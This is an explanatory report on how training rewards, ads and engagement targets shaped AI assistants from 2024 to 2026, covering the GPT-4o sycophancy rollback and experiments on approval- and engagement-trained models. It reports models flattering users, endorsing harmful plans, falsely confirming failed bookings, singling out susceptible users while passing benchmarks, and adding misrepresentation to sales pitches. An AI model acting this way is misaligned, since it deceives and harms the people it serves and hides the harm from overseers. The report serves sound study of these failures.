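# Early indicators of commercial and engagement pressure on AI assistant behavior, 2024 to 2026

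## How assistants are trained, paid for and measured

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT; others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to write code, look up facts, compare products and talk through personal troubles. Each assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Every reply uses computing power, which the company pays for even when the user pays nothing.

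Critics expect companies that make AI assistants to change as search engines and social networks did, which, by a common account, served users well at first and later served advertisers and shareholders at users' expense. Judging whether assistants showed early signs of this change between 2024 and 2026 requires knowing how a company sets its assistant's behavior, who pays for the assistant, and what the company measures.

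### From raw text to a released product

Developers start building an assistant by pre-training a model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. This base model can continue a paragraph but has no consistent way of answering questions. Commercial aims have little influence at this stage, though a developer could add or drop material about particular products. Because the web contains so much marketing copy, a base model may also favor heavily advertised brands without anyone at the company intending it.

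In the next stage, fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Whoever decides what counts as ideal has a large influence on the assistant's manner. If most of the sample responses end with an offer of further help, most of the assistant's replies probably will too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that a company could also train or fine-tune a model to bring in ad revenue, which would leave users little reason to trust its accuracy.

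In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates them with reward signals, which are scores that make some replies more likely in future and others less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends as much on how these signals are weighted as on which ones are used.

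A small invented case shows why. Suppose a company uses two signals and adds them up:

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × user approval

For example, a user might show the assistant a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight (w) of 0.8 and approval has the remaining 0.2, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The ranking changes when w is about 0.57. Giving approval a little more weight can therefore produce sycophancy even if nobody at the company asks for it. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the cost of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025. A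 signal for messages sent or days returned would add to the total score in the same way, and this is the most direct way a growth target could affect the model itself.

After training, the operator can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation that users normally do not see. This is the easiest way to introduce a commercial aim and the easiest to undo, because it needs no retraining. For example, a line telling the assistant to mention a partner's hotels could take effect the same day and would leave no trace in the model.

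Finally, the company chooses between versions. OpenAI first puts a candidate through automatic evaluations, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing it with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This choice can shape behavior even if no reward signal includes usage. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A company that kept whichever candidate people used more at every update would end up with an assistant that people use a lot, for good reasons or bad ones.

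Companies mostly measure usage with a few metrics. Weekly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a seven-day period. Engagement is how much people use it, in visits, messages or minutes. Retention is the share of a group of new users who are still active after a set time. Companies watch these metrics because they tend to rise when a product gets better, but they are a poor guide to why people stay. Someone who sends ten messages where three used to be enough may be enjoying the subject or correcting a bad first answer.

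### Who pays, and for what

Assistant companies need a lot of money, which they earn from subscriptions, business customers, advertising and commissions on sales. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted losses still widened, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

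The clearest contrast is between a subscriber on a flat monthly fee and a user who pays nothing and sees ads. Say that a message costs the company one cent to answer, that the subscriber pays $20 a month, and that ads bring in 1.5 cents per message on average. (The costs and ad income here are invented.)

| Messages in a month | Profit on the $20 subscriber | Profit on the ad-supported user |
|---|---|---|
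| 500 | $15.00 | $2.50 |
| 2,500 | −$5.00 | $12.50 |

Extra messages cost the company money when they come from a subscriber but earn it money when they come from an ad-supported user. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because people used it much more than expected, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (2025).

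A flat fee rewards a company for keeping people subscribed while spending little on answering them. That gives it a reason to offer shorter replies, a weaker model under the same name, or tight usage limits. The company still has a reason to care about engagement, since a subscriber who never opens the app will eventually cancel. The flat fee may not last, however. Digital Today quotes Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, comparing an unlimited plan to an unlimited electricity plan, which in Turley's view makes no sense. If companies start to charge by use, extra messages from subscribers will bring in revenue too.

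Advertising rewards time on screen and conversations that lead toward a purchase. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic also argued that even ads in a separate box, with no effect on the answer, would give a company reason to maximize time spent and return visits, when the most useful exchange might be a short one. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with OpenAI for subscriptions and business contracts, but the arithmetic above supports the argument as long as ads earn more than replies cost. OpenAI says in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that it does not optimize for time spent, and it promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence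 ChatGPT's answers.

The prospect of later subscription income can counter the pressure to show ads. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, modeled a company that decides, query by query, whether to attach an ad. Every reply costs money to compute, only replies with ads bring in immediate income, and ad-free replies build goodwill that later leads to subscriptions. The best policy in their model is to show an ad only when its immediate income exceeds the long-run value of leaving it out. In simulations, ad-heavy policies earned more early on but lost users and subscribers later, and competition from rivals shifted the best policy further toward ad-free replies. However, the model assumes that ads wear users out, and if people barely mind them, most of this restraint disappears.

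Most companies combine these sources of income, and the combination has effects of its own. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopolist that jointly sets the quality, ad load and price of all its plans. Ads can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, but in the model the company also lowers the quality of its middle plans. This makes them a poorer alternative to the premium plan, so the company can charge more for the same ad-free service. ChatGPT already has a somewhat similar menu. Free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. When they reach the limit, a banner may offer them an upgrade or the return of ads. Commercial pressure can therefore affect limits and prices without changing the wording of replies.

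Business customers usually pay per user or by the amount of text the model processes. These buyers are often not the people who use the assistant. A shop that puts an assistant on its website wants sales and fewer calls to its staff, and the developer wants to keep the shop as a customer. Charging by the amount of text also gives the developer some reason to tolerate long-winded replies.

A commission, by contrast, pays only when somebody buys. Shopify merchants were to pay OpenAI 4 percent on sales through ChatGPT's checkout from January 26, 2026, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. This fee rewards completed purchases, especially expensive ones, but not long chats. When OpenAI introduced the checkout in September 2025, it said that product results were unsponsored and that the fee did not affect them. But when choosing between merchants that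 sold the same product, OpenAI considered whether each had enabled the checkout, along with price, quality and availability, Fortune (2025) reported. That rule is part of the shopping software around the model, so tests of the model alone would miss it.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the ChatGPT ad business had annualized revenue of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so ads made up roughly 4 to 6 percent. At Google the share is typically 80 to 90 percent, according to Schneier on Security's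 *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* But OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, assuming 2.75 billion weekly users, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

### Platform decay as a hypothesis

The best-known account of platform decay is the writer Cory Doctorow's *Tiktok's enshittification*, published on the blog Pluralistic in January 2023. In his account, a platform is first good to its users. Once they cannot easily leave, it treats them worse to benefit its business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers depend on it too, it takes the value for itself and its shareholders, and eventually it dies. Doctorow argues that this happens because a platform sits between two groups who need each other and can very easily change how much each gets, without much notice. Amazon, the usual example, sold below cost and ran a clean product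 search, then drew in sellers, and then charged them heavily for fees and for places at the top of that search. The pattern is drawn from famous cases and may not hold in general. In *“Enshittification”, Explained*, the platform economist Paul Belleflamme finds that basic theory supports parts of the story but that other parts are exaggerated.

Some people already apply this hypothesis to assistants. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, a 2026 post for the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, dfewer predicts that quality will stay only high enough to keep users from leaving. How soon a decline would drive users out depends on how hard it is to leave. Facebook's users stayed because their friends were there. An assistant's user can open a rival in another tab, although stored memories and habit discourage some people from switching. Since advertisers and merchants arrived late, the hypothesis predicts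 at most the start of the second stage for 2024 to 2026, with replies, limits or features that disadvantage users and benefit a paying third party or the company's own growth. If answers stayed as good while ad income multiplied, that would count against the hypothesis.

### Four layers of indicator

The evidence consists of four kinds of indicator. In an invented example, the owner of a travel assistant signs a deal for a 5 percent commission on hotel bookings. This is a pressure indicator, a sign that a company has a reason to bias its assistant. The product team then starts choosing between versions in A/B tests by the number of completed bookings. This is a target indicator, a sign of what the company actually optimizes or selects for. Outside testers put the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions and find that partner hotels come first in 60 percent of replies, up from 40 percent.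 This is a behavior indicator, a measurable change in what the assistant says. Travelers also pay $18 more a night for rooms of the same standard, which is an outcome indicator, a measurable change in what happens to users.

Any link in this chain can fail. The owner might sign the deal but not share the commission figures with the people who build the assistant. The team might choose the version that produces the most bookings and get one that is just better at understanding dates. Partner hotels might move up the list but be as good as the others and no more expensive, or travelers might ignore the order. PYMNTS, in *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), relayed a report that OpenAI wants staff to put short-term revenue ahead of a larger user base. That report is about pressure within the company, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers to users have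 changed.

An assistant's behavior is also unreliable evidence of how its company makes money. The travel assistant might have put the same hotels first without a deal, because they appear more often in the text it learned from. A company funded entirely by subscriptions can train its assistant to flatter users by rewarding replies that they like.

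## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, just after the rollback and a long post-mortem on May 2. Together they explain in unusual detail how a company's own choices made an assistant worse.

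### Four days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

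By then users were posting screenshots. In one, ChatGPT said a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Another user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

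People share screenshots like these because they are extreme, and some users were baiting the model, including one mentioned by VentureBeat who pretended to have paranoid delusions. But ordinary requests drew flattery too. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal." OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, so the size of the change is unknown.

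### How the reward changed

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it alone.

A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. It records the user's immediate reaction, before they have acted on the advice, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

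A signal can lose influence even if it stays the same. In an invented example, a user asks whether to put their savings into an untested product. The primary signal scores a candid reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60. The company then adds two signals, each with a weight of 0.3. One is based on thumbs ratings and scores the candid reply 0.50 and the flattering one 0.90. The other is based on how well a reply matches the user's remembered tastes and scores the candid reply 0.40 and the flattering one 0.80.

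| Signals in the total | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Primary and remembered tastes | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.07 | 1.11 |

A team that tried the new signals one at a time would see the candid reply win both times. With both added, the flattering reply wins, because the primary signal now carries only about 63 percent of the total weight. (OpenAI has not published its weights or explained how memory entered the training. It reported that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.)

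Besides training, the system prompt may have contributed to the sycophancy. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X on April 28 that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects." A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new system prompts. According to Goldman, the old prompt instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe," and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

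The post-mortem, by contrast, mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. Both explanations can be true, and the full rollback suggests that OpenAI did not think a better prompt was enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later stated that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does. Still, OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no test that removed one change at a time. Experiments that deliberately train models on approval signals provide better evidence that these signals can cause sycophancy.

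### Why the review missed it

OpenAI's tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. It had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

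The remaining check was the staff who tried the model by hand. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style, but some did report that the model "felt" slightly off. The automatic tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it despite the staff's reports. It later called this the wrong decision. The developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was favoring the metrics over the testers' judgment.

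The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it in the test. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them, even if its advice has not improved. To detect flattery, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on user approval, such as how often the model endorsed a plan with an obvious flaw.

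The update is good evidence of over-optimization on approval, but much weaker evidence of commercial intent. OpenAI trained the model on a proxy for helpfulness until scoring well on the proxy no longer meant being helpful. OpenAI did not give revenue or subscriptions as a reason for the update in either post, and ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025. OpenAI also withdrew a version that its test users had liked, which a company interested only in usage would have been slow to do.

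But OpenAI wrote both accounts, and an honest engineering mistake is the least embarrassing explanation for the company. Its admission that it released the update despite testers' doubts is more believable because it makes the company look bad. Georgetown Law points out that AI companies have an incentive to make products that users enjoy, so seeking users' approval can serve growth without anyone planning it. Later reporting on return rates in OpenAI's A/B tests is evidence about how much growth mattered in the decision.

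The quick withdrawal is only partly reassuring, because the flattery was so crude that people mocked it in public and Altman called the model "too sycophantic and annoying." A milder version might have earned the same good ratings without provoking complaints.

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, which it did not explain in the post. Asking people a month later whether the advice was good would be an improvement, but counting how often they come back would bring the training closer to an engagement target.

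### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on trials, test more closely whether models followed the Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its first post had promised a choice of personalities.

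The promise about sycophancy tests has the clearest evidence. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The model's system card, which describes its safety tests, reports the results. On a fixed set of messages chosen to elicit sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

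These are large improvements, but the card gives only the relative fall in real use. A drop from 10 percent of replies to 3 percent would give the same figure as a drop from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. Training on the score itself also carries a risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a company trying to train sycophancy out of a model might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious." If the graders used in training and testing miss the same subtle flattery, the score will improve even though that flattery remains.

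OpenAI then omitted its sycophancy score from several later system cards. Neither *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) nor *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) includes one, and the safety results in *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also lack one. OpenAI may well still run the test, but without regularly published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether sycophancy has returned.

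OpenAI published more about emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. In October 2025 it tested the August 15 version of GPT-5 on a new set of difficult conversations, and only 50.7% of the replies met its policy. The version released on October 3 scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company had built the set around cases that its models handled badly, so the first figure is not a failure rate for ordinary conversations. Still, a model with much better sycophancy scores than GPT-4o had a serious weakness that OpenAI measured only after release.

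OpenAI then added emotional reliance to the tests it runs before each launch. From March 2026, these tests included simulated users who respond to the model's replies, so that problems that build up over a long conversation can appear.

It is harder to tell whether bad results on such tests can stop a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, and early data from real users suggested the same, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released it and said it was investigating. That may have been reasonable, since the model still did better than the August version. But OpenAI published no threshold at which it would have held the model back, so outsiders cannot check the promise. By September 2026, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.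 This rule is firmer, although alignment covers much more than flattery.

OpenAI has kept its promise to announce small changes at least some of the time. On January 22, 2026, its *Model Release Notes* recorded a system-prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, the kind of change the company had not announced the previous April. However, the entry does not mention any known limitations, which OpenAI had also promised to explain. OpenAI also gave users their choice of personalities, with tones such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant cards do not mention early trials by volunteers.

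### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Many users were upset, and a day after the launch Altman wrote that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. In the same statement, which Willison reproduced, he said OpenAI would "watch usage" in deciding how long to offer it.

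The protesters had different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27 percent expressed a relationship with the model, such as companionship. Other people had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without warning, or objected on principle to losing their choice of model. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. The posts come from people who joined a protest, so they don't show what most ChatGPT users wanted.

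OpenAI responded by restoring the old model and changing the new one. It made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it was too formal, adding touches such as "Good question," according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The company said that sycophancy had not risen in internal tests. It later said that feedback from GPT-4o users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

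OpenAI had made its assistant less sycophantic, and some paying customers asked for the old one back. This complicates the idea that companies impose engaging behavior on users who don't want it. These customers can cancel, so their demand puts commercial pressure on OpenAI. But not all of the demand was for flattery. A warm assistant can still tell someone that a plan is bad, and OpenAI reported better results on emotional reliance for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, although the same feedback had shaped both.

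OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 641 days after its release. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how much people liked it. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1 percent refers to all users, most of them could not have chosen it. Even 0.1 percent of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

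OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement only 15 days in advance. After the August protest, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued that people should get at least several months to switch models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions of GPT-4o before the deadline.

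Retiring a model with such devoted users is some evidence that OpenAI was not simply pursuing engagement, although those users were few and OpenAI had other models to offer them. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The protest was still going in October 2026, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the earliest version from the API too, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By then, one campaigner was asking OpenAI to publish the trained model so that people could keep running it without the company.

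## Experiments that train models on approval and engagement

OpenAI published no test of how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone affected GPT-4o, but other researchers have run more controlled experiments, in which they train a model on approval or attention and compare it with a version that lacks this training. Some use simulated users, while Meta has tested the approach on real users.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

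Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on user feedback can make it manipulative and deceptive. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

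The experiment used four settings. In the first, users described a destructive habit, such as gambling or drinking, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users could not see. In the third, users hesitated over a risky choice, and in the fourth, they asked loaded political questions.

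Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging addictions and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for tickets. The model called the plan "clever" and advised watching the inventory closely. Harmful behavior also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

These results don't show how often a real product would behave badly. Real booking tools usually work, unlike the simulated ones, and in the risky-choice setting the simulated users who took the risk had a good experience. In the first experiments, every user also gave ratings that rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real users would give such ratings.

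### How a model learns to single out a few users

To test that argument, the researchers made only some users in the habit setting susceptible, in one run just 2 percent. The model saw a short profile of each user, like the notes an assistant with memory might keep. Each susceptible user's profile implied that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice.

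Nobody has to program this behavior, because the ratings are enough to produce it. Here are some invented ratings for three ways of answering:

| Way of answering | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with susceptible users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

A model that couldn't tell users apart would get the highest ratings by being candid with everyone. If conversations contain clues about which users are susceptible, training can raise the ratings from each group separately, and the model does best by encouraging only the susceptible users. The gain shrinks as the susceptible group gets smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

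The clue can also be unreliable. With these ratings, encouragement gains 5 points if the user is susceptible and loses 6 if not. If q is the chance that the user is susceptible, encouragement raises the expected rating when 5q > 6(1 − q), or when q is above about 55 percent. Some ordinary users will then be mistaken for susceptible ones and get bad advice. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the model could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with other users.

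The model can also learn to identify susceptible users from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In another run, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the profiles implied gullibility, possibly because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. A rule against exploiting people who seem vulnerable would therefore not prevent all of this targeting.

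This behavior is easy to miss in average scores. In the table, the average rating rises from 7.92 to 8.02, which looks like a small improvement. Only 2 percent of all replies become harmful, and a benchmark without the clue would detect none of them. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

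The researchers also tried to prevent the harm, with mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to stop the model from encouraging bad habits, though it improved benchmark scores. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, and in the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations. But the model then started to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was shown the hidden errors and told to treat concealing them as deception, yet it often failed to filter out this subtler behavior.

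### Training to win customers, votes and attention

A company might also train a model to persuade people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote competing messages based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who chose between the messages, and the model trained on the message that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

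The results for text feedback are below. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
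| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of these six cases, but competitive success was less closely tied to deception than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 posts per hundred for Qwen. Llama also won more attention on social media, but its disinformation fell. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent sales gain with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise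 in disinformation.

The deception was sometimes small. For example, one trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. GPT-4o's judgments are also uncertain, because El and Zou checked by hand only ten flagged and ten unflagged messages for each type of harm. That is too few to show how many deceptive messages GPT-4o misses when only a few in a hundred are deceptive.

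The researchers then repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories. The trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. At least some of the harm therefore depends on how the simulated audience is described.

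Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This was close to the result with simulated shoppers. But the participants only compared texts, while a real customer who buys the "silicone" case can find out what it is made of, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications in ways their simulation does not capture.

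Simulated users are a reasonable guide to first impressions of a short text, but a much poorer guide to how people feel about advice after acting on it or how someone in distress would respond. The sales result is therefore easier to apply to real products than the one about destructive habits. Replacing simulated users with real ones would not solve the problem if a company recorded only their first impressions.

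### How Meta trained its characters for engagement

Meta has described doing this kind of training on a large scale in a real product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain how the company developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and write that their models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics." Companies rarely give such direct evidence that engagement is a target.

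Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. It developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterward.

Each cycle started with conversations from the current version. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, took a varied sample, and had trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. It used these choices to train reward models, which score replies automatically. Meta then trained the new version on the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, followed by reinforcement learning to raise its scores further. If the new version passed offline checks, Meta tried it on real users in a seven-day A/B test. The released version then supplied conversations for the next cycle.

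Meta needed reward models because engagement is a fact about many users over a week, while training needs a score for each reply. The main reward model gives each reply a score, r, and estimates the chance that an annotator would prefer reply A to reply B as

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if A is one point ahead, it is about 73 percent.

Other models predicted what real users would do, such as sending another message within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up. Meta used these two predictions to help choose training examples but decided not to use them directly in reinforcement learning. Meta's users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The thumbs-up model also scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

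The A/B tests measured breadth, or how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth, or how much they used them if they used them at all. The table also gives the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's. Parentheses mark changes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model's win rate |
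|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (−0.4%) | (+3.5%) | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | (+1.4%) | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | (+0.05%) | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | (+0.4%) | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions increased both measures, but their figures show that six did, four of them clearly. The results are still strong evidence that a company can increase engagement by training for it, because Meta randomly assigned real users to the versions. However, the versions changed more than the wording of replies. In version 10, for example, the characters began sending images that users had not asked for.

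Version 12 is an example of what Meta called over-optimization. Its replies won 70.7 percent of the reward model's comparisons on real users' conversations but only 43.7 percent on internal ones, and depth fell in the A/B test. Training had raised its scores from the reward model without making it more engaging. Meta then decided to keep the win rate below 65 percent, ideally around 60, and to treat a large gap between win rates on the two kinds of conversation as a warning. The paper says later versions stayed within these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1 percent and had the largest gain in breadth.

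These safeguards protect against a faulty reward model lowering engagement. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less, so a version that made people more dependent and kept them chatting longer would have looked like a success. Meta did run safety classifiers, have testers try to provoke unsafe replies, and track refusals, emoji and "preachy" tone. But Nie and colleagues don't report sycophancy scores or whether the models affected users' well-being. The replies became less preachy, which could mean fewer needless lectures, fewer useful warnings, or both.

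### From characters to a general assistant

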